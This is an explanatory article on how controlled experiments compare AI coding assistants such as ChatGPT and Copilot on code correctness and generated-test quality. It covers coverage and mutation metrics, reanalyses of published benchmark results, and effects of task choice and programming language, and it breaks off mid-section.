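# How Controlled Experiments Compare AI Coding Assistants on Code Correctness and Test Coverage

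## What is compared and how such an experiment is built

AI coding assistants are products that write program code on request. Each one combines a language model, which is a neural network that produces text and code, with a chat page, a code editor extension, or a program that can open files and run commands. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Researchers compare assistants by giving them the same programming tasks and running the code they write. They want to know which assistant writes code that does what the task requires, and which writes good tests, the small programs developers use to check other code.

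A few informal trials cannot settle either question, because other factors also affect the result. Garousi, Aliyeva and Tüzün (2026), in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code*, reviewed 24 empirical studies published between 2022 and 2025 and found that code quality depended on the wording of the request, the difficulty of the task, the programming language and the model version. The same request, sent twice, could also return different code. So a developer who asks Copilot for a sorting function in Java and ChatGPT for a database query in Python learns almost nothing about which is better. A controlled experiment gives every assistant the same tasks in the same words. It also collects several samples for each task (a sample is the output of one attempt) to measure how much the answers vary. Experimenters need that measurement to tell whether the gap between two assistants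 is larger than the variation alone would produce.

### The assistants, then and now

The first experiments compared a chat tool with a code completion tool. *Analysis of Code and Test-Code generated by Large Language Models* (Beer, Feix and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT and Copilot on twelve textbook algorithms. ChatGPT was then a web page running GPT-3.5, or GPT-4 for paying users. It used the conversation so far as context and replied with an explanation and code, often including a main program that nobody had requested. Copilot was an editor extension that used the comments and code in the working folder as context and suggested a line or a whole function at the cursor. It could not write anywhere else in the file, so the import statements that belong at the top were sometimes missing. Before comparing the two, Beer and colleagues removed the surplus code from ChatGPT's answers and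 added the missing imports to Copilot's.

Both names now cover much more. In *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, the programmer Willison (2026) found that ChatGPT had two modes in August 2026, Chat and Work, each with its own menu of models. Work offered three variants of GPT-5.6 at six levels of reasoning effort. Chat offered five settings but did not show which variant each one used. Work could also run code with internet access and start sub-agents, which are further model sessions that take over parts of a job. OpenAI's coding agent Codex is now part of the same product. An agent here is a model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the errors and revises the code. The Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times reports in *ChatGPT網頁版整合新版Codex！不用GitHub也能直接開發程式* (2026) that a user of the ChatGPT web page can give Codex a task and switch off the computer while Codex writes and tests the program in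 a cloud workspace. By then the models had changed again. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the two new models run in ChatGPT Work, Codex and the company's programming interface.

Copilot has changed just as much. In October 2026 GitHub (2026) listed ten places to use it, including the command line, a phone app and a cloud agent. The available models also change often. In the week of 9 November GitHub added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (GitHub, 2026). The following week it added OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol (GitHub, 2026), and two of Microsoft's own coding models, which GitHub (2026) presented as a step from light assistance to agentic software engineering. Users can also leave the choice to Copilot Fusion, released in October, which picks one or more models for each prompt (GitHub, 2026). Sometimes a single model does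 the whole job. In other cases a cheap model writes a draft and a stronger one starts again if the draft fails a quality check, or a second model reviews the draft and the first revises it.

GPT-6.2 Astra runs in both ChatGPT and Copilot, so a difference between the two products may come from the instructions and tools each company adds rather than from the model. It may also come from how often the agent runs and repairs its code before returning it, since what looks like one attempt can include many. An experimenter therefore has to record the product, mode, model, effort setting and date. With Fusion, even these details don't identify which model answered.

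In one of the 24 studies that Garousi and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT solved 65.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 46.3% for Copilot and 31.1% for Amazon's CodeWhisperer. These scores are for early versions of all three, so they are no use for choosing an assistant today, but the procedure that produced them is still usable.

### One function and its tests

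A small example is enough to define most of the terms. Suppose the task reads: "Sending a parcel costs 5 euros, or 8 euros if it weighs more than 10 kilograms." A correct solution in Python is

```python
def fee(weight):
    cost = 5
    if weight > 10:
        cost = 8
    return cost
```

and a test for it could be

```python
class FeeTest(unittest.TestCase):
    def test_heavy(self):
        self.assertEqual(fee(12), 8)
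```

This is a unit test, which calls one small piece of code with a chosen input and checks the result. The `assertEqual` line is the assertion, where the tester states the expected result. Several unit tests for the same code make up a test suite.

Line coverage is the share of executable lines that a test suite runs. The only test in this suite uses a parcel of 12 kilograms and runs all four lines of the function's body, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that the suite tests. The `if` condition can be true or false, and the test covers only the true case, so branch coverage is 50%.

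Unlike either of these figures, mutation score depends on whether the tests detect mistakes. A tool makes copies of the function, each with one small deliberate fault, and calculates the percentage that fail at least one test. For example, it might introduce four faults by changing 5 to 6, 8 to 9, `>` to `<`, and `>` to `>=`. The test with 12 kilograms detects the second and third faults, so the score is 50%. Adding a test with a parcel of 3 kilograms detects the first as well. Only a test with exactly 10 kilograms detects the fourth.

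| Test suite | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 kg | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 12 kg and 3 kg | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| 12 kg, 3 kg and 10 kg | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same three calls without assertions | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the reason to measure coverage and fault detection separately. A test suite can run every line and branch without checking any of the results.

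A reference implementation is a solution known to be correct, here the function above. Reference tests are the tests that the experimenters use to decide whether an assistant's code is correct. An assistant might misread "more than 10" as "10 or more". If asked for the function, it would write `>=`, and the code would fail a reference test with a parcel of exactly 10 kilograms. If asked for tests, it would assert that `fee(10)` equals 8, and that assertion would fail on the reference implementation, although the implementation is right. If the experimenters ran the assistant's tests on the assistant's code instead, everything would pass because both contain the same mistake.

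### The chain from task to result

With these pieces in hand, an experiment runs through six steps.

1. The experimenters choose the tasks and, for each, write or borrow a reference implementation and reference tests.
2. They write the prompts, the requests that go to the assistants, and fix the names of classes and functions so that the reference tests can call the result.
3. They collect samples, several for each task and assistant, and keep each sample from influencing the next.
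4. They execute the samples: generated functions against the reference tests, generated test suites against the reference implementation.
5. They turn the outcomes into scores, such as the share of correct samples or the average coverage.
6. They apply a statistical test, which estimates how often a difference at least this large would turn up if the assistants were equally good.

A bachelor thesis by Hansson and Ellréus, one of the 24 studies in the review, shows the steps of such an experiment in a simple form. They asked ChatGPT and Copilot to write six algorithms in Java, 50 times each, for a total of 300 samples per assistant. They ran the samples against unit tests, checked them for style violations, and compared the results with the Mann–Whitney U test, which uses ranks and does not assume normally distributed scores. Beer and colleagues later reused the six algorithms, added six more,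 and extended the experiment to Python and to generated tests.

That extension added test code as a second product to grade. Program code and test code come from separate requests and need separate scores, since an assistant may well do better at one than the other. Beer and colleagues counted a generated program as correct only if it passed every reference test for its algorithm, and a generated test suite as correct only if every test in it passed on the reference implementation. They also measured the coverage of test suites, because a correct suite can leave much of the program untested. The single test with 12 kilograms, for example, is correct but misses half of the branches. High coverage isn't enough either, because a test that expects `fee(12)` to be 5 runs the same lines as one that expects 8.

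### Leaderboards and repositories

Most published rankings of assistants come from leaderboards, which list entries by their score on a shared set of tasks. In November 2026 GitHub (2026) entered Copilot Fusion on the public leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4.1, a benchmark for command-line agents. A month earlier GitHub had reported that Fusion, at its highest setting, scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index. This was within two points of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Opus 5.5, and Fusion's average cost per task was about half as much. The announcement gives no margin of error, so readers cannot tell whether a second run would rank the two in the same order.

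The two entries also differ in their models and in the software around them, and the score does not separate the effects of each. An experiment on whole products has the same problem unless the experimenters can select the same model in each product. Unlike a ranking, the experiment includes repeated samples and a test of whether the difference in scores could be due to chance. It also lets the experimenters vary one thing, such as the programming language, and measure how the score changes.

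Other researchers collect code that people generated with an assistant and put into public repositories, or conversations that people have shared. The tasks are real, and the code has to fit into a larger program, which no textbook algorithm requires. But developers decide which assistant gets which task and what happens to the answer. In one study in the review, of ChatGPT conversations linked to software projects, developers left most of the generated code out of the project and heavily modified the part they merged. Code in a repository has therefore often been selected and edited by developers. If one assistant's code looks better there, its users may have been more careful or may have asked for easier things. Repository data can show which problems reach real projects, but they are a poor basis for ranking assistants.

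The studies in the review strongly favour experimental control. Garousi and colleagues found that they mainly use curated problem sets, such as HumanEval and exercises from the interview-training site LeetCode, and that short algorithmic problems are the most common task.

### What the studies measure

Garousi and colleagues found 143 candidate papers with ChatGPT's help. Their final set had 24 papers, including two that the AI search had missed. They sorted the outcomes these studies measured into six kinds, and most studies measured more than one kind.

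| Outcome | Studies out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Functional correctness: does the code run and give the right results? | 18 |
| Security | 13 |
| Maintainability | 12 |
| Complexity and structure | 9 |
| Reliability and consistency | 7 |
| Efficiency | 4 |

Functional correctness is measured most often, which is unsurprising because a computer can check it by running tests and the other qualities matter less in code that does the wrong thing. It seems safe to call correctness the usual starting point, but the review's exact counts, eighteen studies for correctness and thirteen for security, are less reliable. The review names only eleven of the eighteen correctness studies, although its appendix describes at least two more that measured test success, and it names twelve of the thirteen for security. The appendix also credits the thesis by Hansson and Ellréus with findings about prompt patterns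 that come from a different study. An AI system helped to extract the data, and the human check evidently missed some errors.

The 24 studies differed so much in tasks, measures and methods that Garousi and colleagues could not combine their results into one estimate. Most of the studies summarised their results with averages and distributions, and only some also ran a significance test, the sixth step of the chain.

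The six outcomes do not include the quality of tests that an assistant writes, partly because the search looked for papers on generated code and its quality and did not mention test generation. The review, though broad, therefore addresses only one of the two questions. Evidence on the other has to come from experiments that grade the test suites assistants write.

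## The twelve-algorithm experiment on ChatGPT and Copilot

Beer and colleagues graded both generated programs and generated tests in a single experiment, and they published enough of their counts for a reader to redo much of the arithmetic. The scores are out of date because the samples come from autumn 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. Beer and colleagues warned that OpenAI might withdraw that model, making their results harder to repeat. In July 2024, a month before the paper appeared, OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini.

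### Tasks and samples

All twelve tasks are textbook algorithms, most of them from a popular online list of algorithms that every programmer should know. Six work on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by edges:

- Breadth-first search and depth-first search visit the nodes, the first level by level and the second by following each path as far as it goes.
- Dijkstra's algorithm, Bellman–Ford and Floyd–Warshall find shortest paths.
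- Kruskal's algorithm finds the cheapest set of edges that connects all the nodes.

The other six are merge sort, quicksort, binary search in a sorted list, binary-to-decimal conversion, the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit) and Egyptian fractions. An Egyptian fraction is a sum of different fractions with a numerator of 1, such as 1/2 + 1/3, which equals 5/6.

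Each assistant wrote every algorithm 50 times in Java and 50 times in Python, which produced 600 programs for each combination of assistant and language and 2,400 in total. Beer and colleagues started a new session between samples.

The experimenters prompted for tests in three ways and collected 10 test suites per algorithm with each. The first prompt described only the class and its methods. The second also included a correct reference implementation from an outside source. The third instead included a program that the same assistant had written earlier and the experimenters had verified. Each assistant therefore produced 360 test suites per language, for a total of 1,440 across both assistants and both languages.

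### The prompts

Each prompt consisted of a few comment lines in the target language. The Java prompt for Bellman–Ford specifies a class called `BellmanFord` with a static method that takes a list of edges, a source node and the number of nodes. The method should return a map with the shortest path to every other reachable node, or null if the graph contains a negative cycle. A negative cycle is a loop whose weights add up to less than zero, so every trip around it makes the path shorter and no shortest path exists. The last line specifies an inner class, `Edge`, with public integers for source, destination and weight.

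The prompts specify names and types for the reference tests, and the Java prompts specify more of them than the Python prompts do. For Kruskal's algorithm, the Java prompt defines an edge class with named fields, whereas the Python prompt asks only for "a list of edges". A Python program could reasonably return an edge as `(0, 1, 7)` or `[0, 1, 7]`, which Python treats as unequal. For Egyptian fractions, the Java method must return a list of whole numbers, most obviously the denominators. The Python function can return any list, including one that contains the text "1/2". Unless the reference tests accept all these forms, some Python programs will fail because of their output format.

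In a few cases, even the task differs between the two languages. Breadth-first search has to return the parent of each node in Java, but the list of visited nodes in Python. Merge sort has to change the given list in Java, but return a sorted list in Python. A difference between the Java and Python results in this experiment is therefore partly due to the different prompts.

The test prompts call for a test class with at least three test cases. For the graph algorithms, they also include the graphs, which makes the task harder. An assistant can write Bellman–Ford from memory without working out any paths, but to write a test for it, the assistant needs the right answer for a particular graph.

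In the third graph of the Java prompt, with node 0 as the source, the path from 0 to 1 to 3 has length −1 + 2 = 1, but a detour through node 4 is shorter, with length −1 + 2 − 3 = −2. A test that expects 1 for node 3 will therefore fail on a correct implementation. In the second graph, the loop from 1 to 4 to 3 and back to 1 adds up to −4, so the only correct answer is null. GPT-3.5 had to produce such answers as text, without a program to calculate them.

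### ChatGPT wrote better programs, Copilot better tests

Before grading the test suites, Beer and colleagues repaired by hand those with errors that kept them from running. The results were:

| | ChatGPT, Java | Copilot, Java | ChatGPT, Python | Copilot, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 536 of 600 (89.3%) | 453 of 600 (75.5%) | 475 of 600 (79.2%) | 375 of 600 (62.5%) |
| Correct test suites | 135 of 360 (37.5%) | 179 of 360 (49.7%) | 103 of 360 (28.6%) | 141 of 360 (39.2%) |
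| Average coverage | 58.8% | 57.2% | 85.9% | 82.0% |

ChatGPT wrote correct programs more often than Copilot, by 14 percentage points in Java and 17 in Python. In Java, Copilot wrote 147 incorrect programs and ChatGPT wrote 64. Both assistants did better in Java than in Python, ChatGPT by 10 points and Copilot by 13.

The counts may be slightly off. Beer and colleagues spread the work over several computers and found that the same samples sometimes got different results on different machines, even with the same tool versions. They could not remove all of these differences but describe the remaining ones as small. Such differences are unlikely to explain gaps of 83 and 100 programs.

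For test suites the ranking reverses. Copilot leads by 12 points in Java and 11 in Python, and Beer and colleagues found these two differences statistically significant, like the two for programs. The reversal also holds up when the suites are split by prompting approach:

| Correct suites out of 120 | ChatGPT, Java | Copilot, Java | ChatGPT, Python | Copilot, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 41 | 54 | 33 | 54 |
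| Reference implementation supplied | 44 | 61 | 30 | 48 |
| Assistant's own code supplied | 50 | 64 | 40 | 39 |

Copilot is ahead in five of the six comparisons and one suite behind in the sixth. It is ahead even when the prompt contains no code, so better use of the code in the prompt can't fully explain its lead. The experiment does not identify the cause. The two products differed in their models, the context they used and how they returned code, and any of these could have mattered.

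Both assistants score far lower on tests than on programs, but part of that drop comes from the grading. A suite counts as correct only if every test in it passes, and the prompts ask for at least three tests. If each suite had exactly three tests and mistakes were independent, ChatGPT's 37.5% in Java would mean that about 72% of its individual tests were right (0.72³ ≈ 0.37). Real mistakes are probably not independent, because an assistant that misunderstands what a method returns is likely to get several tests wrong at once. Even so, the score for whole suites is not the share of individual tests that are right.

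Coverage gives a third ranking, with ChatGPT slightly ahead in both languages. Its 1.6-point lead in Java was statistically significant, but its 3.9-point lead in Python was not. Coverage is also the only one of the three measures on which Python scored higher than Java, and the gap was wide. But the experimenters used a different coverage tool for each language, so the gap does not show that the Python tests were more thorough.

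Which assistant is better therefore depends on what the developer wants. In their discussion, Beer and colleagues suggest choosing ChatGPT for both correct, high-quality code and test cases. Their counts support this for code. On tests, ChatGPT has a small advantage in coverage, and Copilot has a considerably larger one in correctness. A developer who has to discard or repair every wrong test would have good reason to prefer Copilot. The paper's conclusion is closer to the data, since it credits Copilot with more correct test cases.

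### A significant difference that was not there

Beer and colleagues also checked the programs' code quality, by which they mean compliance with style rules, not whether the code works. In Java, 98.09% of ChatGPT's lines and 98.13% of Copilot's were free of violations. In Python, the figures were 88.20% and 90.15%.

The paper is inconsistent about whether code quality differed in Java. Its summary lists code quality as significantly different in both languages, with p (the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference) below 0.05. But its table gives p = 0.814 for Java, and the results section also reports no difference.

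ChatGPT's 600 Java programs contained 394 violations and Copilot's contained 366, or 0.66 and 0.61 per program. ChatGPT had slightly more programs with no violations (359 against 343), but also more with three or four. These counts don't suggest a real difference, so the summary's entry for Java must be a mistake. The summary is right about Python, where the table gives p = 0.007 and Copilot's programs averaged about 2.0 violations, compared with 2.4 for ChatGPT's.

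The error matters because readers in a hurry rely on the summary, and they would report that the assistants differ in the quality of their Java code when the experiment found them practically identical.

### The spring 2023 baseline

Half a year earlier, Hansson and Ellréus had measured 87.33% correctness for ChatGPT and 89% for Copilot on the six Java algorithms that Beer and colleagues later reused (*Code Correctness and Quality in the Era of AI Code Generation*, 2023). The difference of five programs out of 300 was not significant.

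The two assistants differed more clearly in code quality. Hansson and Ellréus found that 98.52% of ChatGPT's lines were free of violations, compared with 94.07% of Copilot's, a significant difference. ChatGPT produced programs with no violations 80.7% of the time, and Copilot did so 64.7% of the time. By autumn, Copilot had caught up on the same six algorithms.

Beer and colleagues compare their Java results with this baseline and write that Copilot's correctness dropped to 75.5%, while ChatGPT's rose to 89%. Copilot's spring score of 89% is an average over six algorithms and its autumn score of 75.5% is an average over twelve, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that Copilot became worse in those six months. If the six added algorithms were harder for Copilot, its average would fall even if the product had not changed.

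The published statistics show that this is what happened. Beer and colleagues also compared the two rounds on the six shared algorithms alone, using the Mann–Whitney test. When every outcome is either right or wrong, the test's statistic, U, depends only on how many samples are correct in each group. With 300 samples per group, U is 45,000 if the two counts are equal, and it moves by 150 for each sample by which they differ. The paper reports a U of 44,700 for Copilot, so the counts differ by two. The baseline count was 267, so the new one must be 265 or 269, and only 265 fits the reported z-score. Copilot's other 188 correct Java programs must then belong to the six added algorithms. The same calculation works for ChatGPT.

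| Correct Java programs | Shared six, spring 2023 | Shared six, autumn 2023 | Added six, autumn 2023 | All twelve, autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 262 of 300 (87.3%) | 298 of 300 (99.3%) | 238 of 300 (79.3%) | 536 of 600 (89.3%) |
| Copilot | 267 of 300 (89.0%) | 265 of 300 (88.3%) | 188 of 300 (62.7%) | 453 of 600 (75.5%) |

On the six shared algorithms, Copilot's score barely changed, going from 89.0% to 88.3%. Its overall score fell to 75.5% almost entirely because of the added algorithms, where fewer than two thirds of its programs were correct. ChatGPT also did worse on the added algorithms, but its overall score doesn't show this because it improved on the shared six. Nearly all of that improvement came from a single algorithm.

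The table also helps explain why the later experiment found a significant difference in correctness between the assistants when the baseline had not. In autumn, ChatGPT was 33 programs ahead on the shared algorithms alone, and the added ones widened the gap by another 50.

Even for the shared algorithms, the two columns do not compare quite the same products. In July 2023, between the two rounds, GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* announced an improved Copilot model that went "beyond Codex", the OpenAI model that today's coding agent is named after. Copilot's nearly identical scores in spring and autumn may therefore come from two different models.

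## Choosing tasks and languages, and how the choice moves the scores

An assistant's score depends on the tasks used to test it, as the drop in Copilot's Java average showed. Experimenters take tasks from four main sources: textbook algorithms, LeetCode problems, the short functions of HumanEval, and methods or classes from real software projects. The tasks get closer to a developer's work in roughly that order, but they also get harder to specify and grade.

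### Textbook algorithms and LeetCode problems

A textbook algorithm needs little explanation, doesn't depend on other code, and has a reference implementation that is easy to find. Experimenters can control almost everything except what the assistant has memorised, since solutions appear in many books, libraries and repositories. Such tasks also leave out most of what developers do. Corso, Mariani and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Java Methods*, point out that developers can usually take these algorithms from a library, and that much of the code they write checks data, handles errors or controls a user interface.

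LeetCode has far more tasks, and each comes with a difficulty label, starter code in several languages and ready-made tests. This makes very large experiments possible, such as that of Siros, Singelée and Preneel (2024), who ran Copilot on 1,760 problems in each of Java, C++, Python and Rust. But each problem asks for a single, carefully described function, with no surrounding project.

In one of the first such experiments, *An Empirical Evaluation of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, Nguyen and Nadi (2022) picked only 33 problems at random (4 easy, 17 medium and 12 hard). They requested each one in Python, Java, JavaScript and C, and submitted Copilot's first suggestion to LeetCode. *Assessing and Analyzing the Correctness of GitHub Copilot's Code Suggestions*, by Mo, Wang and colleagues (2025), reported on all 2,033 problems in the same four languages. Both studies measured Copilot as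 a source of single suggestions, so their scores are out of date for anyone choosing a tool today.

| Problems solved | Java | Python | C | JavaScript | At least one language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 problems (2022) | 57.6% | 42.4% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% |
| 2,033 problems (2025) | 57.7% | 41.0% | 29.7% | 54.1% | 70.0% |

(Nguyen and Nadi's text gives 23 problems solved in at least one language, but their table shows 24, the figure used here.)

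The Java and Python scores match almost exactly, but JavaScript moves from last place to second and C drops to last. With 33 problems, the margin of error is about plus or minus 15 points, which could explain the change for C but not the one for JavaScript. Copilot may have improved between the two experiments. In 2022, 11 of the 33 JavaScript solutions crashed, at least one of them because it called a helper function that Copilot had not written. Copilot's developers told Nguyen and Nadi that each suggestion was supposed to contain only one function. If a later version wrote the helpers too, JavaScript's score would rise a lot.

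The small experiment alone could not have established Java's lead over Python. Seven problems were solved in Java but not in Python, and two in Python but not in Java. If neither language had an advantage, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 18% of the time. A 17-point gap on 2,033 problems is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Difficulty affects the scores even more than language does. Mo and colleagues found that Copilot solved 89.3% of easy problems, 72.1% of medium ones and 43.4% of hard ones. The same assistant would therefore score about 46 points higher in an experiment with only easy problems than in one with only hard problems. Even a moderate change in the mix, to the proportions of easy, medium and hard problems that Nguyen and Nadi used, would lower Copilot's overall score from 70% to 64%.

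Success rates also varied by topic, from 49.5% to 90.1%. Graph problems were hardest in C and Python, while prefix sums and heaps were hardest in Java and JavaScript. Half of the twelve algorithms in Beer and colleagues' experiment work on graphs, so their choice of topics may explain some of the gap they found between Java and Python.

### HumanEval and the wording of a task

OpenAI's researchers wrote the 164 HumanEval tasks themselves in 2021 so that a model could not simply copy the answers from a website. Each task gives the first line of a Python function and a docstring, a description inside the function that usually includes a few examples. Each task also has a reference implementation and about eight tests. Because the functions are short and independent of other code, HumanEval gives experimenters nearly as much control as textbook algorithms do. Its instructions were also new to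 assistants in 2021, though they may not be now.

Yetiştiren, Özsoy and colleagues (2023) reported the early HumanEval scores for ChatGPT, Copilot and CodeWhisperer in *Evaluating the Code Quality of AI-Assisted Code Generation Tools*. They collected one sample per task by hand from the January 2023 versions of the tools. Then they repeated the experiment twice, once with every function renamed `foo` and once without the docstrings.

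| Correct functions out of 164 | ChatGPT | Copilot | CodeWhisperer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 107 (65.2%) | 76 (46.3%) | 51 (31.1%) |
| Function renamed `foo` | 101 (61.6%) | 69 (42.1%) | 45 (27.4%) |
| Docstring removed | 36 (22.0%) | 33 (20.1%) | 24 (14.6%) |

The three assistants rank in the same order in every row, but the gaps between them vary. ChatGPT solved 31 more tasks than Copilot with the full prompt but only 3 more without the description, so most of its lead came from tasks it could solve only with the description. An experimenter who left out the descriptions would have found the two assistants nearly equal.

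An assistant can sometimes solve a task without a description because the function's name and parameters reveal what it should do, as in `has_close_elements(numbers, threshold)`. Other names reveal only part of the task. The name `string_to_md5(text)` suggests that the function returns a standard checksum, but not that it must return `None` for an empty text. An assistant that handles the empty text correctly without the docstring has probably encountered the task before.

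The same experimenters had tested an older version of Copilot, which solved 28.7% of the tasks. The newer version solved 46.3%, an increase nearly as large as the difference between Copilot and ChatGPT.

### Methods from real projects

Corso and colleagues looked for realistic tasks that they could still grade by running tests. They searched popular open-source Java projects for methods that developers had added between 1 January and 10 June 2023. Each method needed a descriptive comment, and the project's own tests had to run at least 80% of the method's statements. They selected 100 of the 560 methods that qualified and deleted the code inside them.

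In June 2023 the researchers asked Copilot, ChatGPT, Google's Bard (now called Gemini) and the completion tool Tabnine to write the missing code. Copilot and Tabnine worked in an editor with the project open, while ChatGPT and Bard received the text of the surrounding class. A method counted as correct if it passed the project's tests and two of the researchers judged that it behaved like the original.

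| Correct methods | Copilot | ChatGPT | Bard | Tabnine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained (20) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Uses other methods of the same class (28) | 14 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Uses other classes of the project (52) | 8 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| All 100 | 32 | 23 | 15 | 13 |

(The group sizes here are the sums of the published results. The paper's text gives 25, 30 and 45.)

Every assistant except Tabnine, which was weak throughout, got a much smaller share of the tasks right when the method depended on other classes. Such methods made up 406 of the 560 that were eligible, but textbook algorithms, LeetCode and HumanEval contain none. If the three groups were weighted by their share of those 560 methods, Copilot's score would fall from 32% to about 25% and ChatGPT's from 23% to 18%. Tabnine, at 13%, would overtake Bard, at 10%. This estimate is rough because Corso and colleagues deliberately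 included unusually complex methods, but it shows that a ranking can depend on the mix of tasks.

The order of ChatGPT and Copilot also changes from one task source to another:

| Tasks | Date of samples | ChatGPT | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | January 2023 | 65.2% | 46.3% |
| Six textbook algorithms, Java | Spring 2023 | 87.3% | 89.0% |
| 100 methods from projects, Java | June 2023 | 23% | 32% |
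| Twelve textbook algorithms, Java | Autumn 2023 | 89.3% | 75.5% |

ChatGPT leads clearly in two rows and Copilot in one, and there is no real difference between them on the textbook algorithms of spring 2023. Copilot's lead on project code may not come from its ability to see the whole project, because it also led by 10 to 6 on the self-contained methods, where the rest of the project should not matter. Twenty methods are too few to settle this, and both products changed during the year.

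Rankings of newer models show a similar mismatch. Copilot Arena, built by a team at Carnegie Mellon University, ranks models by the suggestions developers prefer while working on their own code. *Copilot Arena Helps Rank Real World LLM Coding Abilities* (2025) reports that the best models in Copilot Arena differed from the best ones on fixed sets of short exercises. However, developers can prefer code that later turns out to be wrong, so the two kinds of ranking measure partly different things.

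### Whole classes, invented and real

A class combines data with the methods that work on it, and larger programs consist of many classes. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) tested how well language models write whole Python classes. They used seven models without any assistant software: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-OSS, Codestral, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Coder. The newest date from August 2025, so these results are also becoming outdated.

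The synthetic tasks were 100 classes written for ClassEval, a 2023 benchmark. The real tasks were 400 classes from GitHub projects. Half came from CodeSearchNet, a 2019 collection that developers often use to train code models. The other half came from repositories created on or after 31 March 2025, which was after the models' known training cut-offs (the dates their training data ends). The prompt for each class was its skeleton, meaning the names, parameters and docstrings without the code.

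A tool called Pynguin generated tests from the original classes, and each class's score was the share of tests it passed. This scoring is more lenient than Beer and colleagues' rule, which counts a program as incorrect if it fails a single test.

The models scored between 84% and 89% on the synthetic classes and between 25% and 34% on the real ones. On the synthetic classes, 72% of the errors were failed assertions, so the code ran but gave a wrong result. On the real classes, almost half were attribute errors, which occur when code uses a property or method that an object does not have. A model without access to the rest of the project has to guess many of these names.

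Rahman and colleagues checked whether dependencies explained the gap, but it remained nearly as large among classes with few links to other code. It was also nearly as large after they adjusted for Pynguin's lower branch coverage of the real classes (59%, compared with 93%). No prompt included the rest of the project, so they could not test the effect of showing it to the models. A developer's coding agent can open the other files and run the code before it answers, so their advice that organisations should expect pass rates of 25–34% on real classes goes too far.

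Six of the seven models scored higher on the newer classes than on the older ones, the opposite of what we would expect if they had memorised public code. For five of the six, the difference was small enough to be chance, but for GPT-OSS it was 9 points and significant. The newer classes were also longer, averaging 188 lines compared with 74, which if anything should have made them harder.

This is evidence against a large benefit from familiar code, but a small one is still possible. Codestral was the only model that did better on the older classes, and its plausible range runs from 4 points in favour of the newer code to 14 in favour of the older. CodeSearchNet is also a collection of separate functions, so even a model trained on it may not have had these whole classes in its training data.

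For the third comparison, Rahman and colleagues gave the models the full documentation, a random part of it (about 60% of the text) or none. Full documentation raised the average score by at most 3.1 points over no documentation, and none of those differences was significant. Scores with full and partial documentation differed significantly in 2 of 14 cases, by 2.7 points for Codestral on the older classes and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V3 on the newer ones. For 89% of the individual classes, the score did not change at all.

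Removing the docstrings from HumanEval cut ChatGPT's correct answers by two thirds. The contrast probably comes more from the tasks and tests than from the models. A HumanEval docstring contains nearly the whole specification, while a docstring in a real project often gives a purpose but omits which properties the other objects have. Automatically generated tests may also miss behaviour the docstring describes. The finding therefore does not mean that developers can stop describing what they want.

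Examples helped more than documentation. When a prompt with partial documentation also included two similar classes from the older set, five of the seven models gained between 4 and 7 points on the newer classes. With full documentation there was no significant gain.

### Fair comparisons across languages

Comparing Java with Python, or two assistants across several languages, requires the same tasks and equivalent tests in each language. The most careful method is to translate the tasks by hand. HumanEval-X, published in 2023 with the code model CodeGeeX, extends HumanEval to C++, Java, JavaScript and Go this way. People wrote a solution to each task in every language, and the tests check the same behaviour.

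Translating tasks automatically takes less work than translating them by hand, and it covers more languages. MultiPL-E, for instance, converts HumanEval into 19 languages. But a one-line assertion in Python can become many lines in Java, and a mistake in the conversion can make a task harder in only one language.

Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LCB*, avoided most of this work by having every program read and print text. A Python test might be `assert binomial_coeff(5, 2) == 10`. In their version, the program reads the line "5 2" and has to print "10", so the same test works in any language. Their tasks come from *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Python benchmark that regularly adds new problems from LeetCode and two programming contest sites. They ran 24 open-weight models, which anyone can download, in twelve languages, ten times each, on problems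 from February to May 2025.

| Solved at the first attempt | Python | Java | C++ | Rust | Average of 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 74.0% | 73.9% | 75.8% | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (medium effort) | 71.1% | 70.4% | 72.3% | 70.5% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 66.3% | 67.8% | 68.0% | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 64.4% | 40.8% | 44.2% | 2.8% | 22.7% |

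The four models score within 10 points of each other in Python, but in Rust the best solves 71% of the problems and the worst 3%. Qwen3 is ahead of GPT-OSS in Python and 23 points behind it in Rust, so a team that writes Rust would have chosen the wrong model if it had relied on Python results alone.

Averaged over all 24 models, Python had the highest score, 48%, followed by Java and C++ at about 44%. But in the three Copilot and ChatGPT experiments that included both Java and Python, Java scored higher. Which of the two scores higher therefore depends on the model, the tasks and the prompts.

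Comparing languages fairly requires prompts that contain the same amount of information, as well as translated tests. Java requires a type for every parameter and result and Python does not, so a Java prompt can easily contain more information, as Beer and colleagues' Java prompts did. Experimenters can correct for this by adding type hints to the Python prompt or describing the output format in words in both prompts.

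Some differences remain even with equal prompts:

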